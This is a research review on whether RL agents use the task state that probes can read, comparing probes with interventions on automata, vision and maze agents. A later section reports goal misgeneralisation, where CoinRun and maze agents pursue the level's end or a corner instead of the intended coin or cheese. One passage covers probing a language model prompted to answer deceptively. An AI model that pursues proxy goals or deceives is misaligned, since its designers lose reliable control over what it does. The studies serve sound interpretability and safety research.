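The upper bound is loose for mod_5. Multiplying 0.37 by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a limit of $0.82B$, but the first step of the argument already limits the signal to $0.5B$, since winning chances can't differ by more than 1. The full bound is tighter than $0.5B$ only when about 15 or more steps remain.

A simple calculation shows that mod_5 can mix much faster. If the last $r$ digits are all random, the final number is equally likely to be any of $2^r$ consecutive numbers. The count of multiples of 5 among them varies by at most one, depending on where the run starts. An earlier action therefore changes the chance of winning by at most $1/2^r$, or about 0.001 for ten random digits. This limit halves with each additional random digit, and Allchin's exact calculations show the same halving.

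More seriously, the bound doesn't fully match the problem it is meant to explain, because it concerns credit for early actions, and in parity an agent benefits from keeping count only on the last step. The last action gets a clear reward, and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so the signal from the end of an episode can still train the memory. Allchin acknowledges this possibility.

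Parity is probably hard for a related reason. If the memory misses even one chance symbol, the parity it implies is right only half the time, so a partial count earns no more than guessing and training has little to build on. A stronger algorithm may be able to start learning from episodes with as few as four symbols. On the larger counters, early choices do affect the best achievable reward, and the bound is more relevant.

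The bound also applies only to the start of training, because an agent that has learned to react to later symbols no longer meets its assumptions. PPO's credit estimates are also more elaborate than the simple rule used in the derivation. Allchin presents the argument as a candidate mechanism, not as proof of how learning proceeds. The argument doesn't imply that permutation automata are unlearnable, since PPO learned mod_3, which is one of them.

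### Testing the prediction

Whatever the mechanism, anyone with the transition table can check for permutation structure before training an agent. Allchin used this to predict which of the 153 random automata would be hard. The prediction also used control leverage, which measures how much of the benefit of controlling every symbol the agent gets from controlling half of them:

$$L = \frac{V_{\text{opt}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

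For parity, $L$ is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. The rule that permutation automata with a leverage of 0.5 or less are hard had no errors on the original 15 tasks, but the new automata were a fairer test of it.

| Structure | Automata | Perception gaps | Planning gaps | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
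| Not a permutation automaton | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Perception gaps occurred in 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%) and in 20 of the 50 others (40%). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also holds under random play, where the linear probe finds gaps in 93 of the 103 and 19 of the 50.

Leverage did much worse. The rule had classed the 38 high-leverage permutation automata as easy, but 30 of them had perception gaps, nearly the same proportion as in the group classed as hard. A rule that fits 15 tasks perfectly can easily be overfitted to them. Allchin now uses leverage only as a rough measure of severity within the permutation class.

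The result shows that permutation structure predicts a missing state, but it is weaker evidence for the credit argument. When an automaton merges states, recent symbols often reveal the current one. A network that retains a few recent symbols will therefore give a good probe reading even if it never learned to track the state. In a permutation automaton, recent symbols alone don't reveal the state. This difference could produce a large gap between the groups even without a credit bottleneck.

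Credit also does not explain most of the 20 failures outside the permutation class. On those automata, an early action's effect on the reward tends to persist, so the signal should have been available. Allchin tried several other structural measures, and none separated the failures from the successes. Some of the failures are shortcuts that earn good reward without the state, and others are ordinary training failures.

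Some evidence on how often such tasks arise in practice comes from seven automata that Allchin reconstructed from real process logs, covering procurement, hospital care, loans, building permits, billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and PPO learned them all. In five, the process reaches a final state and stays there, and in the other two the outcome depends only on the last few events. Two other automata, built from checksum and divisibility rules, were permutation automata and were hard, but Allchin had chosen those rules because they looked difficult. The seven process automata are also heavily simplified, and five of them have only two states, so they are weak evidence that an agent would learn the state of the full workflow.

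## What it means to say a representation is unused

When a probe can read the task state from an agent's memory but the agent still plays badly, we might say that the policy isn't using the state. Allchin found this combination, called the planning gap, on 21 of the 153 random automata. Calling the state unused doesn't specify how the network gets from its memory to an action, and at least four different conditions can produce the gap.

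### Four conditions behind one word

Hand-built parity agents show the differences. If every agent tracks the count perfectly, a probe would score perfectly on all of them.

The counting agent from the earlier comparison stores the parity, but its output layer gives the parity no weight, so changing it never changes an action.

If the output layer is connected backwards, an agent with the last turn always makes the total odd. It wins only when chance picks the last symbol, and then half the time, so it wins 25% of episodes. Its normalised reward is 0.33, half of what random play earns. The stored parity completely determines this agent's last move, so calling the parity unused would be wrong, even though the policy exploits it badly.

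A third agent plays 0 on every turn until the last symbol, and then picks whichever symbol makes the total even. This is optimal play. In a 32-symbol episode the agent has about 16 turns, and it gets the last symbol in only half of episodes, so changing the stored parity would change its action on about one turn in 32. A tester who averaged over all turns might dismiss such a small effect as noise.

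The remaining condition is that a different controller could use the same memory. With a new output layer, the counting agent could win 75% of episodes with the rest of the network unchanged. If the agent lost the count after 16 symbols, no new output layer could recover the count for the last turn of a long episode, although a probe would still read it well in the early steps.

| Condition | Test |
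|---|---|
| The state has no effect on actions | Change the state in the activations, using a method that has worked elsewhere, and look for any change in action |
| The state affects actions, but the policy exploits it badly | Make the same change, and compare the agent's action in each state with the best one |
| The state affects actions only in some situations | Repeat the change separately for each situation, such as each number of steps left |
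| The state has no effect now, but a retrained controller could exploit it | Freeze the memory and train a new controller on it |

A representation can be called "unused" only if intervening on it has no effect on the agent's actions. Even then, the intervention can't show whether a new controller could exploit the representation.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers studying language models met this problem first. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) examined models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input word, rather than from training on the task. In synthetic tasks, they also distributed properties through the data as random noise, and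 probes still recovered them well above chance.

A probe's accuracy in reading a variable is therefore weak evidence that the variable was useful in training. Similarly, the recurrent Q-learners' memories kept some information about numbers that drifted at random.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing use directly, by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. They could then ask, for example, whether BERT needs to represent parts of speech in order to predict a missing word. The simplest form of removal deletes one direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

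$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The bracket measures how far $h$ extends along the probe's direction, and the subtraction sets that component to zero. The probe's weighted sum is then the same for every input. A different probe might still find the property along another direction, and the tester would then have to remove that direction too.

Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property was not correlated with how much the task depended on it. So a tester can't assume that an agent's behaviour depends on the variables that a probe reads best.

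### Changing the state and watching the action

Removing a variable can show that it matters, but not that the policy responds to it in the right way. A tester who knows the automaton can run a stronger test by replacing one state with another and predicting the new action.

1. Fit a linear probe and find the direction that separates the current state $q$ from a chosen alternative $q'$. If $a_q$ and $a_{q'}$ are the probe's weights for the two states, the direction is $d = (a_{q'} - a_q)/\lVert a_{q'} - a_q \rVert$.
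2. Pick a step where the agent has the choice, and record its greedy action, meaning the one it gives the highest probability.
3. Replace the activation $h$ with $h + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is large enough that the probe now reads $q'$.
4. Run the rest of the network from the edited activation and record the new greedy action.
5. Check whether this is the action that $q'$ calls for.
6. Repeat the edit with a random direction in place of $d$ and the same $\lambda$.

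The random direction serves as a control, because any large enough disturbance will change some actions. In a memory of 128 numbers, a random direction typically overlaps with $d$ by about 9% (one divided by the square root of 128), so editing along it leaves the decoded state almost unchanged. If random edits produce the predicted action as often as the targeted ones, the targeted edits give no evidence specific to the state.

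Moving the activation along a random direction is a fairly lenient control, because it mostly affects parts of the memory that may not matter much to the policy. A stricter control would move the activation along a direction that encodes something else the policy needs, such as the number of steps left.

Steps where $q$ and $q'$ call for the same action can't count as failures, because the right response to the edit is no change. A greedy action can also stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Measuring the change in all the action probabilities, as Galozy's behavioural distance does, would detect such effects.

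### What the pattern tasks show

Allchin's clearest planning gap is on ends_with_1000, a task in which the sequence must end with 1000. The probe gap was 0.62, and the reward was 0.41 of the optimum. Linear and non-linear probes could both fully decode the state, whether the moves were random or the agent's own.

Under the rules of the task, acting on the state would probably not make the agent do well. The agent always receives the number of steps left, so it can play optimally without the state by choosing 1 when four symbols remain and 0 after that. Each of the last four symbols is then right with probability 0.75, because the agent picks it half the time and it is right by chance in half of the other cases. This gives a success rate of $0.75^4$, or 31.6%, and no policy can do better, because all four symbols have to be right.

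Here is how some simple policies would do on long episodes, by calculation from the rules.

| Policy | Success rate | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 6.3% | 0.20 |
| Always choose 0 | 10.5% | 0.33 |
| Always continue the pattern from the current state, ignoring the steps left | 14.7% | 0.46 |
| Choose 1 with four steps left, then 0, ignoring the state | 31.6% | 1.00 |

The policy that continues the pattern uses the state on every turn, but it earns less than half of the optimum because it completes 1000 repeatedly without timing the last one. The trained agent's 0.41 is slightly lower. The reward and the probe can't show whether the agent used the state constantly and ignored the clock, or followed the clock unreliably and ignored the state.

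The probe reading is also less impressive than it looks. The state on this task depends only on the last four symbols, so a linear probe could read it perfectly from an agent that merely kept those symbols in memory. (The 0.62 does reveal one thing about behaviour. With random symbols, the latest symbol would be a 1 half the time, and the probe could beat guessing by at most 0.50. The agent must therefore have been favouring 0s.)

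This also helps explain why direct supervision on the true state, tested earlier, raised the reward on this task by less than 0.20. The agent's main problem was probably timing, which more information about the state doesn't fix.

Allchin ran the intervention on a similar planning-gap task, ends_with_101, and on seven policies trained with an additional loss for predicting the true state. Each figure is the share of edits after which the greedy action matched the prediction.

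| Policies | Edits along the state direction | Random edits of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| ends_with_101, reward only (5 runs) | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Trained to predict the state as well (7 policies) | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

In two of the five runs on ends_with_101, editing the decoded direction affected actions about as much as random edits did. In the other three, it had a larger effect, so the direction clearly had some influence on actions and "unused" is the wrong description, despite the poor reward. Allchin rightly concludes that a planning gap means control is suboptimal even though the state can be decoded, and that the gap does not by itself establish that the state is unused.

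The other two runs are harder to interpret. The policies may have ignored the state, or the edits may have failed to change it in a way that could affect the policy. A third possibility is that an agent plays ends_with_101 using only the number of symbols left. It can play optimally by choosing 1 whenever it has the turn with three symbols left, 0 with two left and 1 with one left. Such an agent would not respond to edits of its state. A null result on this task is therefore compatible with both very good and bad play, although these agents played badly.

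The seven policies trained with the additional loss are a partial positive control, since they show that the method can work in networks of this kind. The control is only partial because the loss trained those networks to make the state easy to read, which gives an edit along a probe's direction the best chance of working. A policy trained on reward alone might represent the state in a messier form. Even in the seven policies, between a third and two thirds of the edits failed to produce the predicted action.

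The main limitation of this evidence is that Allchin reports edits on ends_with_101 but not on ends_with_1000 or the 21 random automata with planning gaps. Five agents trained on each of those 21 automata, and we don't know how many of these agents held a state that had no effect on their actions.

### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

Three recent studies compared probes with interventions in more detail, but none studied an agent trained by reward to control an environment. They therefore show what can happen inside a network, but not how often it happens in agents like Allchin's.

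Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causality in both directions within one network. They trained a vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. The transformer divides an image into patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through 12 layers. An additional list, called the CLS token, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

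Their test used pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and another with only A. They ran the network on both, copied the activation at A's position from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, and let the network finish. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is in both images. Copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could barely read the total count from the shape patches in those layers.

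In the last layers, the pattern reversed. Probes read the count from the shape patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern over 20 image pairs.

Their tentative explanation is that later layers overwrite anything placed in the CLS token in the middle of the network, because they are still collecting information from the shape patches, and that the CLS token already has this information by the last layers. If that is right, the count was unused only in particular places at particular depths. The network as a whole clearly used it. An edit to a recurrent agent's memory could fail for the same reason if the agent recomputes the state from later observations.

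The copying experiment replaced everything at a position, so it doesn't show that the middle-layer patches held a count. They may instead have held information used to compute one. In images with four shapes, copying patches moved the answer towards the right total but never all the way.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a case closer to the planning gap, in which a variable is easy to read but its direction does nothing. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a network of 27 million weights that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two memories, a fast one and a slow one. It trains on correct solutions, not on reward. On Sudoku, linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. On mazes, a probe on the slow memory identified valid paths with 95.7% accuracy. (These are raw accuracies on yes-or-no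 questions, so always guessing the commoner answer would account for part of them.)

Removing the probe's directions changed performance no more than removing random ones, but wiping the entire slow memory at every step lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

Rodrigues and Kang then looked for the important part with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They removed the 50 most strongly active features and compared the result with that of removing 50 random features.

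| Network and measure | 50 strongest features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, cell accuracy | −3.63 points | −3.40 points |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points |
| Sudoku, retrained with gradients through all steps | −29.64 points | −29.63 points |

They conclude that the computation is spread over the whole memory. They also acknowledge that a feature's strength may be a poor guide to its importance, so the features that matter may be in the dictionary without being among the strongest. In either case, deleting one probe direction was a poor test of whether the network used the constraints. If the information is spread over many directions, most of it survives the deletion.

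Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the choice of direction can matter. They started with a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, when it has been prompted to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so this direction had an effect. They then broke the direction into sparse-autoencoder features and asked which ones caused the effect.

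One ranking scored the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and another by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both. Removing features that ranked high on both changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

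A larger disturbance can't explain the difference. In a related comparison, the 16 features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for 16 features from both lists, yet removing the probe-aligned features changed fewer answers. The contrast was weaker, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. A tester who removed only the features that best matched the probe would have badly underestimated the variable's influence, though it is hard to say by how much.

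An effect on the answer also does not mean that the model uses the variable well. In one test of 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was correct.

### Why an edit can do nothing

To call a state unused, a tester needs an edit that changes the state the rest of the network receives without changing the agent's actions. An edit can fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

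The memory may hold several copies of the variable. Suppose an agent stores the parity in three places and acts on the majority. An edit that flips one copy changes neither the majority nor the action, even though the policy depends entirely on the parity.

The probe may have found a different copy of the information from the one the policy uses. If two numbers in the memory always match, a probe can use either equally well, and its training doesn't favour the one that feeds the output layer. If the probe uses the other one, the edit changes a number that doesn't affect the policy's output.

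A non-linear code raises a different difficulty. If an agent stores seven remainders as points around a circle, a straight push from one remainder towards another can stop short or overshoot, and land at a point that represents no remainder. The probe will still assign that point to a remainder, because every input gets a label. The policy may respond unpredictably, because such an activation never occurred in training.

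Unnatural activations can create false effects as well as false nulls. A large edit may cause behaviour that has nothing to do with the variable. Tiwari and colleagues cite two requirements from earlier research. An intervention should be complete, meaning it changes the target property everywhere, and selective, meaning it leaves unrelated information alone. These requirements conflict because a wider edit is more likely to change every copy of the property, but also more likely to damage something else.

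The best protection is a positive control, an edit by the same method in a case where it ought to work. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show what can happen when the control fails. They studied the reasoning a language model writes before answering puzzles with several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5-4B, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy which candidate the model was about to name. To test whether this signal controlled the model, they pushed the activations at layer 20 in the direction the probe associated with a different candidate.

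Han and colleagues had decided in advance to check first that the push could change the model's final answer when applied at the point where the model gives it. The push changed none of 400 answers. The code was altering the activations, because pushes at other positions changed the next piece of text in 20 of 400 cases. But because the push failed this check, they recorded the result as uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

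They then ran an exploratory test that replaced the whole layer-20 activation with one from just before the model named another candidate. The model named that candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% when they added noise of the same size. They decline to compare this result with the failed push. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the zero out of 400 that these activations don't matter.

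Swapping the whole activation avoids most of the problems with directions. It changes every copy of the information at once, works however that information is encoded, and uses an activation that the network produced. But it also changes everything else in the activation. As Han and colleagues point out, the activation just before a name must carry whatever the model needs to write that name, so the swap was almost guaranteed to succeed.

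A purely recurrent agent's action probabilities depend only on its memory and the current observation. If we replace its memory with one from another run that received the same observation, its action probabilities are guaranteed to become exactly those of the other run. We could have learned the result of this swap from behaviour, without examining the network's internals.

The fixed-observation comparison can establish that a state has no effect. If the action probabilities match in every pair of runs that share their recent symbols but differ in task state, nothing in the memory that distinguishes the two states affects the current action, however the network stores it. A probe on the same memories is still needed to show that the state is represented. The tester should also continue both runs with identical inputs for several more steps, because a state that doesn't affect the current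 action may affect a later one.

This approach won't work for ends_with_1000, where any two histories with the same last four symbols are in the same state, so suitable pairs don't exist. The approach suits parity much better, because histories with the same recent symbols are often in different states.

### Refitting a controller on frozen features

None of these interventions shows whether the stored state could support better play. To test that, the tester freezes the part of the network that maintains the memory and trains a new output layer to replace the old one. If the agent earns much more reward with the new layer, the memory already held the necessary information and the old layer failed to use it well.

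Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, used this procedure to compare image encoders, the parts of a network that turn a screen into a list of numbers. They trained the encoders on recorded play from nine Atari games without showing them the rewards. They then froze the encoders and trained only the layers that estimate the value of each action, with 100,000 steps of play per game. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. The rest of the training was the same, so most of that difference should come from the encoders.

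Zhang and colleagues also probed each frozen encoder for whether the current screen brought a reward. The encoder with the worst probe score (52.7 out of 100) produced the weakest agent, the one with the best (70.3) produced the strongest, and the rank correlation over all the encoders was statistically significant. Probing for the action an expert would take predicted agent performance less well, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two ways of averaging the game scores. So a probe can predict how well a new controller will perform, but this depends on what information the probe tests for. None of these encoders came from a failed agent, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it would make a failed agent succeed. Allchin did not try the method on the planning-gap agents.

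A tester who trains a new controller on the agent's memory has to decide how powerful that controller should be. Suppose the memory represents six states as points spaced evenly around a circle. A linear probe can identify each state. But if the best action alternates between two options from one state to the next, no linear output layer can choose correctly in all six, because no straight line separates alternate points on a circle. A controller with one hidden layer could. In that case, the memory held the state in a form that the old output layer couldn't use. The new controller should have no memory of its own, or it might learn to track the state by itself.

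A new controller trained by reward may fail for the same reasons as the first one, such as poor exploration. When the automaton is known, the tester can avoid this by training the controller to copy the best action at each step. The new policy will also lead to histories that were rare under the old one, and the frozen memory may lose track of the state in those histories.

Even a large gain doesn't prove that the new controller relies on the task state. On ends_with_1000, the controller could reach the optimum by using the number of steps left instead. To check, the tester can remove the task state from the frozen features and refit the controller. If the gain remains, it came from something other than the task state.

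Refitting also doesn't show whether the original policy used the state. With a new output layer, the counting agent that ignores the parity and the agent that acts on it backwards would both go from poor to optimal reward. Only an intervention or a careful comparison of their actions can distinguish them.

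## Agents that encode the intended goal and pursue another

An agent can play well and still earn low reward if it pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that remain capable in a new environment but appear to optimise something other than the reward they were trained on. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment.

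The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. In another example, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.

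The reward was correct in both cases. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour the first. More varied training levels help a lot. Misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected them anywhere.

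To define the phenomenon, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The calculation compares two probabilities that an agent would take a given path. The first is averaged over possible goals $R$, assuming the agent pursues each one. The second is averaged over policies $d$ that have not been optimised for any goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or policy. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. On hand-made paths in a small grid, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to paths leading to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to mostly random paths.

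This definition doesn't refer to activations, so an agent that runs past the coin might not represent it at all, might represent it with no effect on its actions, or might be drawn to it too weakly to change course. Coins and cheese are visible, unlike the running parity, so these agents don't need memory to find them. The question is whether the network detects the object in the image.

### Inside the maze network

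Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents in detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image region by region.

They began with behaviour, at the "decision square" where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They collected 5,239 mazes that had such a square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it ignored the cheese only in a minority of cases. Three distances predicted which cases these would be with 82.4% accuracy:

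- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The first distance contributed most to the prediction, since leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point. The effect of the third, the straight-line distance, is more surprising because walls make it irrelevant to the best route, yet it helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. The agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close.

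Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the scene. They found 11 channels in which the active spot moved with the cheese, but they identified these by eye and did not measure how accurately a probe could read the cheese's position. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choice, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

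The 40% may understate how often the swap worked, because the new cheese position may call for the same move as the old one. The 11% is more of a problem, because a channel that carried only the cheese's position should have produced almost no change. A further test compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random by measuring the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

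| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels had 70% of the full effect, so they probably carry other information about the maze too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis would predict.

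The most striking experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. Setting one point in channel 55 to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this over many targets, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of following the shortest path to each target, adjusted for its length $t$:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

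The geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves averaged 0.647 with edits to channel 55 alone and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. At 0.7 per move, the chance of walking ten steps without a wrong move is only about 3%, so control was far from complete. The mouse was also harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but an artificial spike may also be a poor imitation of what real cheese does to those channels.

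### Neither absent nor unused

Several channels in this network track the cheese's location in the maze, and changing those channels changes where the mouse goes. The network therefore both represents the cheese and uses that representation. In some mazes, though, the corner influences the mouse more strongly than the cheese does.

A second kind of edit supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made moves towards the cheese much less likely, and in many mazes the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. They built a similar vector for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both edits produced both effects.

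Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not weaken the agent's attraction to the corner. The experiments show that the cheese representation influences the agent, but they do not isolate whatever outweighs it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, addresses that question by comparing activations between pairs of mazes that differ in one feature. The attraction to the corner may not require a visible target. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a maze agent that kept moving to the top right when there was no explicit goal.

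A probe could not have shown how the agent weighs the cheese against the corner, and interventions run only in mazes where the agent strongly favours the corner could have made the cheese look unused. Varying the cheese's position more in training is probably the most promising fix. Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalised better as the region where the cheese was placed during training grew.

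### The coin is still an open question

Mini and colleagues also looked briefly at other maze agents from the same series. Two of them, trained with the cheese either exactly in the corner or within the top-right 2 × 2 squares, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. This behaviour doesn't show whether they represent cheese elsewhere. Similarly, the behaviour of the standard CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, doesn't show whether it represents a coin placed elsewhere.

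Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent of this kind in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. (Several of them work for Aligned AI, whose own algorithm the paper promotes.) The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, while a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the agent dodging enemies better. Langosco and colleagues made a better comparison by estimating how often their agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. It got the visible coin somewhat more often, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

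The researchers also examined the agent's critic, the part that predicts future reward. Over 950 images, it predicted much higher reward near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This is evidence only about the critic's output, and the shared layers beneath it could still encode the coin. The critic's predictions also don't reliably indicate what the policy will do. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases.

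Some evidence suggests that a CoinRun network can detect coins. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) broke one layer's activations into a few recurring patterns and labelled them by hand. One pattern responded to coins. At one point, a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin, and the critic's estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) then tested the same published network on levels where the coins had been moved. The agent ignored the coins and ran to the end of the level.

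So at least one network had something like a coin detector and still ran past coins. It is less clear what happens to the detector when the coin moves. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins, several patterns included coins, often mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They call the results somewhat inconclusive. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2020 article, pointed out two possible explanations. The coin pattern may respond less in the new levels, or it may respond as before but affect the critic less. He expected a mixture of both. The first would be a failure to represent the moved coin, and the second a failure to use the representation.

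No published study appears to have trained a probe to read the coin's position from the activations of an agent that ignores the coin. Such a probe would have to learn from levels where the coin is placed at random, because in the agent's training levels it could succeed by finding the end wall. It would also need to be compared with a probe trained on the raw image, where a yellow coin may be easy to find.

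The next step would have to be an intervention. *Understanding RL Vision*, for example, edited a network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, which raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised it to 32.20%, so the network had other ways of detecting them. Editing a single coin detector could likewise leave an agent with other ways of detecting the coin.

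### Moving the coin to test intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a behavioural test for what an agent intends. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if only the car's destruction were guaranteed, so destroying the car was a side effect.

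When we can't inspect an agent's preferences, we can test whether it intends an outcome by fixing that outcome and seeing whether its policy changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun by considering a coin placed directly in front of the agent. The standard agent still continues to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained on varied coin positions takes the coin and no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

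The test matches their underlying definition only if the agent behaves optimally under every such change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They accept that real systems may not fit this description exactly. A complete test would also have to consider the coin in combination with every other possible reason for acting, which is infeasible. They can conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Touching the coin ended the episode in training. If the same rule applies in the test, a coin directly in the agent's path stops both agents, so a coin slightly off the path would tell them apart better.

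Like other behavioural tests, this one can't show whether the standard agent failed to detect the moved coin or detected it and ignored it.

### Looking for goals in other agents

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later LessWrong post, looked for goals in a maze agent with four kinds of object as possible targets. The average activations followed almost the same pattern for each object, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers, and differed mainly in overall strength. Shifting the activations by a constant amount redirected the agent. In Mini and colleagues' network, by contrast, the position of the active spot indicated where the cheese was. A probe designed for one of these encodings might miss the other.

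*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, examined an agent whose partner was heading for one of three corridors. By step 4, a probe on the agent's activations identified the partner's corridor with 75.5% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the agent's memory shifted its next action slightly but did not change its longer-term behaviour. This is weak evidence that the agent ignored its partner's goal, because the edit may have been too weak or incomplete to replace the agent's representation of that goal.

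A larger toy agent, which plays Craftax, shows why a probe for goals needs a baseline. Craftax is a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. In a preliminary experiment, linear probes on the agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, accurately predicted the next item it would gather or make. But probes on the raw observation did about as well, since an agent standing next to a tree with an empty inventory will probably gather wood. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

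Changing the weights worked much better. Copies of the agent received extra training on new rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, and then only the most-changed weights were moved back into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copies. Moving the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

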